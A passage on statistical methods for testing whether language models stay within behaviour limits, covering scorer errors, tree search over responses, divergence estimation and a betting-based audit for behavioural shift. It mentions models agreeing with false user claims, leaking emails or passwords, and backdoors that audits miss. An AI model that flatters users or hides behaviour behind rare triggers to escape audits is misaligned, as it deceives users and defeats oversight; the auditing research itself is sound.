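Many benchmarks and preference datasets come with responses already written, typically two for each prompt. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points out that scoring these responses doesn't measure the model's behaviour in use, because their average score doesn't depend on the model. Razeghi bounds the gap between this average and the model's real rate using the total variation distance between the distributions of the dataset's responses and the model's own. For a yes-or-no score, the gap is at most the total variation distance itself, which is half the published bound. Long responses from two sources hardly ever coincide, so this distance is usually close to 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing.

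Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two written responses doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the example model gives a particular correction a probability of 10^(−10) and a particular agreement 10^(−12). The correction is then 100 times as likely as the agreement, and the same might be true for every pair in the dataset. But these responses make up almost none of the model's output, so it can still agree with insistent users 38% of the time with different wording. If the candidates don't include clarifying questions or refusals to answer, the dataset also can't be used to measure how often the model would give them.

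### Errors in the scorer

Even with the right responses, scoring errors can produce the wrong result. Suppose a model agrees with false statements in 1% of its responses, and the scorer catches all of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. The measured rate is 1% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 3%. If the limit is 2%, the model is inside the region but fails the test, and drawing more responses would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

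If the scorer flags a share f of clean responses and misses a share g of violations, the true rate is

(measured rate − f) / (1 − f − g).

This recovers the 1% in the example, but the tester has to know f. Suppose the scorer flagged six of 300 responses that people checked and found clean. The 95% interval for f runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be anything from 0 to 2.3%. For strict limits, money can therefore be better spent on checking the scorer than on sampling more responses. The checked responses should come from the model under test, because another model's phrasing may confuse the scorer more or less often.

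Missed violations lower the measured rate. If a scorer misses three violations in ten, a true rate of 7% is measured as 4.9%, and the model passes the 5% test. If the scorer is part of the definition, such discrepancies don't count as errors, but passing then shows only that the model rarely produces responses that this scorer flags.

### Searching instead of sampling

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate limits on the violation rate for a single prompt without random sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by exploring the tree of possible responses. (It is unrelated to Beaver-v3, the model trained with Safe RLHF.) Each step takes the most probable text that is still unresolved. If the text is unfinished, one run of the network gives the probability of every possible next token. If the text is a complete response, the scorer classifies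 it. The true violation rate is at least the total probability of the violations found so far, and at most that total plus the probability of everything unresolved.

Suppose responses to an insistent prompt stop after two tokens. The first pass shows that 60% of responses begin with "That's", 36% with "You're" and 4% with something else. The second shows that "That's" is followed by "false" 95% of the time, and the third that "You're" is followed by "right" 90% of the time. The correction "That's false" therefore has a probability of 57% and the agreement "You're right" 32.4%, which leaves 10.6% unresolved. After three passes, the rate of agreement is known to be between 32.4% and 43%, so the model certainly exceeds a 5% limit on agreement for this prompt.

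Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can resolve every text above a given probability in fewer forward passes than their search. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, and counted a prompt as risky if its violation rate was above 10%. On a toxicity task, their search certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer passes. Each prompt took about two minutes.

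However, the sampling method in this comparison is a weak baseline. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses drawn instead of using the binomial interval, so repeated responses contribute nothing and the total grows slowly. On the toxicity task, Gemma-3-12B's average violation rate was at least 68%, and the search used 595 passes per prompt. Responses were at most 32 tokens long, so ten ordinary draws would have taken at most 320 passes, and four violations among the ten are enough to show at 95% confidence that a violation rate is above 10%. The real advantage of the search is that its limits hold with certainty, given the scorer.

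The search is also much better at showing that a model breaks a limit than that it meets a strict one. To show that a model meets a 5% limit on a prompt, the search has to leave less than 5% of the probability unresolved. On the toxicity task, it left between 22% and 39% unresolved on average, depending on the model. The problem is much worse for longer responses. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 32-token response has a probability of 3.4%, but the most likely 300-token response has a probability of about 2 × 10^(−14). No search could cover a useful share of such responses one at a time.

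### Limits on most prompts or on every prompt

To check a chance constraint, the tester judges each sampled prompt and then computes a binomial interval for the share that fail. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts, each pairing a request with an adversarial system prompt, and counted those that their search certified as risky. In a privacy task, a prompt was risky if the model gave out an email address from a leaked collection in more than 10% of responses. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of the five models.

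They counted unresolved prompts as not risky, which is the cautious choice when trying to show that a model violates the constraint. A developer trying to show that a model meets the constraint would have to count them as risky.

Without token probabilities, a tester needs many responses to reach each verdict. Suppose a chance constraint allows at most 5% of prompts to have an agreement rate above 5%. In one valid test, the tester draws 62 prompts and 59 responses to each, and passes the model only if it agrees in none of the 3,658 responses. Testing a 5% limit on the average agreement rate takes 59 responses in total, again with no agreement. The chance-constraint test would also fail nearly every model that agrees 2% of the time on every prompt, although these models easily meet the constraint. To pass them reliably, the tester would have to allow some agreement and draw even more responses.

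No sample can confirm an every-prompt constraint over an open-ended set of prompts. If 300 sampled prompts are all known to meet the limit, the tester can be 95% confident that the prompts which break it have less than 1% of the weight under μ. That supports a chance constraint with α = 1%. A larger sample lowers this figure but never brings it to zero. Two models can agree on every tested prompt and differ elsewhere, so the model may still break the limit on an untested prompt. Checking every prompt is practical only for a short list. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes by running 32 at a time. At five seconds per prompt, the 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token prompts would take about 20 million years.

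A single violating prompt is enough to refute a constraint that covers every prompt, though, and search can find violations that sampling would almost never produce. Nazeri and colleagues expand the branches of the response tree that look both probable and harmful, judging harmfulness by the network's internal activations. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer violations, but their total probability is still a valid lower limit on the violation rate. In one test, they asked a small Llama model for software to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted any mention of three named packages as a violation. They gave each method a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no violations and gave an interval of 0 to 9.2% for the rate, while the search gave a lower limit of 4 in 100 million. This refutes a claim that the rate is 0%, but doesn't show whether it is below 5%.

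### Estimating the distance from a reference model

A tester can check whether a model is in a KL ball by drawing responses from it and averaging log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The average is correct in expectation, but a few rare responses with large log-ratios can contribute most of the divergence. The extreme policy in the password example has a true divergence of 1 nat only because 9.5% of its responses print the password. With ten samples, there is a 37% chance that none contains the password, and the estimate is then −0.1 nats, although a KL divergence can't be negative.

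Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce this problem in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Their estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results, so it accounts for every possible next token, not only the one sampled. If the first token determines whether the password follows, every sample gives exactly 1 nat. The estimate is never negative, its variance is never higher than that of the simple average, and it requires little extra computation because the models calculate all the next-token probabilities anyway.

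Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The model's divergence from the original was 6.76. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the simple average. Doubling the number of samples would give about the same improvement. This could decide whether a model is judged to lie in a ball of radius 7, because two standard deviations above the estimate is 6.98 with the new method and 7.08 with the simple average. Another popular estimator, designed never to be negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its estimates vary so much because it includes the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), which is occasionally enormous.

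None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper limit. Suppose the model gives some response once in 10,000 times and the reference model never gives it. The divergence is infinite, but a simple average over 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of missing the response and giving a finite figure. Zero probabilities like this occur because some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. The newer estimator would detect the problem as soon as a sample reached the point where the model can choose a token that the reference model never chooses, even if the sample itself did not include that token. It could still miss a difference that appears only after a rare opening. Amini and colleagues also assume throughout that the divergence is finite.

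For a max-divergence ball, sampling can disprove membership but can't prove it. One response with a log-ratio above the radius shows that the model is outside. Suppose the model prints a password once in a million responses and the reference model prints it once in a trillion. The log-ratio is 13.8 nats, but the tester needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the password. An even rarer response could have a larger ratio, so no number of samples can prove membership. The developer has to derive a bound on the log-ratio from how the model works, as one can for a model that returns one of n draws from a safe model.

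Total variation is much easier to test. It equals the average, over the model's own responses, of max(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y), 0), and each term is between 0 and 1. With 600 sampled responses, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true distance is at most 5 percentage points above the estimate. Rare responses can hardly affect total variation, which makes it easy to estimate but also means that a total variation ball gives little protection against them.

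### Testing for a shift in behaviour

These estimates need token probabilities from both models, which an outside auditor often can't get. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare only the scores of the two models' responses. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, so each model has a distribution of scores over prompts and responses. The test starts by assuming that the distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance ε, and looks for evidence that it is larger.

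Each network φ in a class of small neural networks converts a score into a number between −½ and ½. The distance is the largest difference between the two models' average converted scores that any φ in the class can produce. This defines a ball around the original model that is much looser than a KL ball, because changes to the model that leave the pooled distribution of scores the same don't affect the distance.

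The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and trains φ on the scores seen so far to tell the models apart. For each new prompt, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε.

If the true distance is within the tolerance, no betting strategy has an expected wealth above 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

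The wealth grows more slowly when the tolerance ε is larger. Suppose that betting with φ would increase the wealth by a steady 10% per prompt if ε were 0. The wealth would then reach 20 after 33 prompts with ε = 0.0038, and after about 155 with ε = 0.076.

Richter and colleagues tested tolerances ranging between these two. The lower one, 0.0038, was the distance that Llama 3 8B moved when they changed only its sampling settings, and the upper one, 0.076, was its distance from a version tuned to refuse less. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity and tested each variant 24 times, with 4,000 samples per test. At the lower tolerance, the test detected all five variants every time. Detection fell as they raised the tolerance, and near the upper end the tests were consistently negative.

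Detection should fall when a variant's true distance is within the tolerance. But the most toxic variant, tuned partly on describing computer code in words, was further from the original than the version tuned to refuse less, so its distance was above 0.076. A negative result for it at that tolerance would mean the test had missed a real change.

The test assumes that the model is in the ball, so a negative result doesn't establish that it is. The auditor may have drawn too few samples. To establish membership, the auditor has to assume instead that the model is outside and put an upper limit on the distance. This is straightforward with a yes-or-no scorer, because the distance can't exceed the difference between the two models' violation rates, and the auditor can compute an interval for that difference. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes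 such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare trigger.
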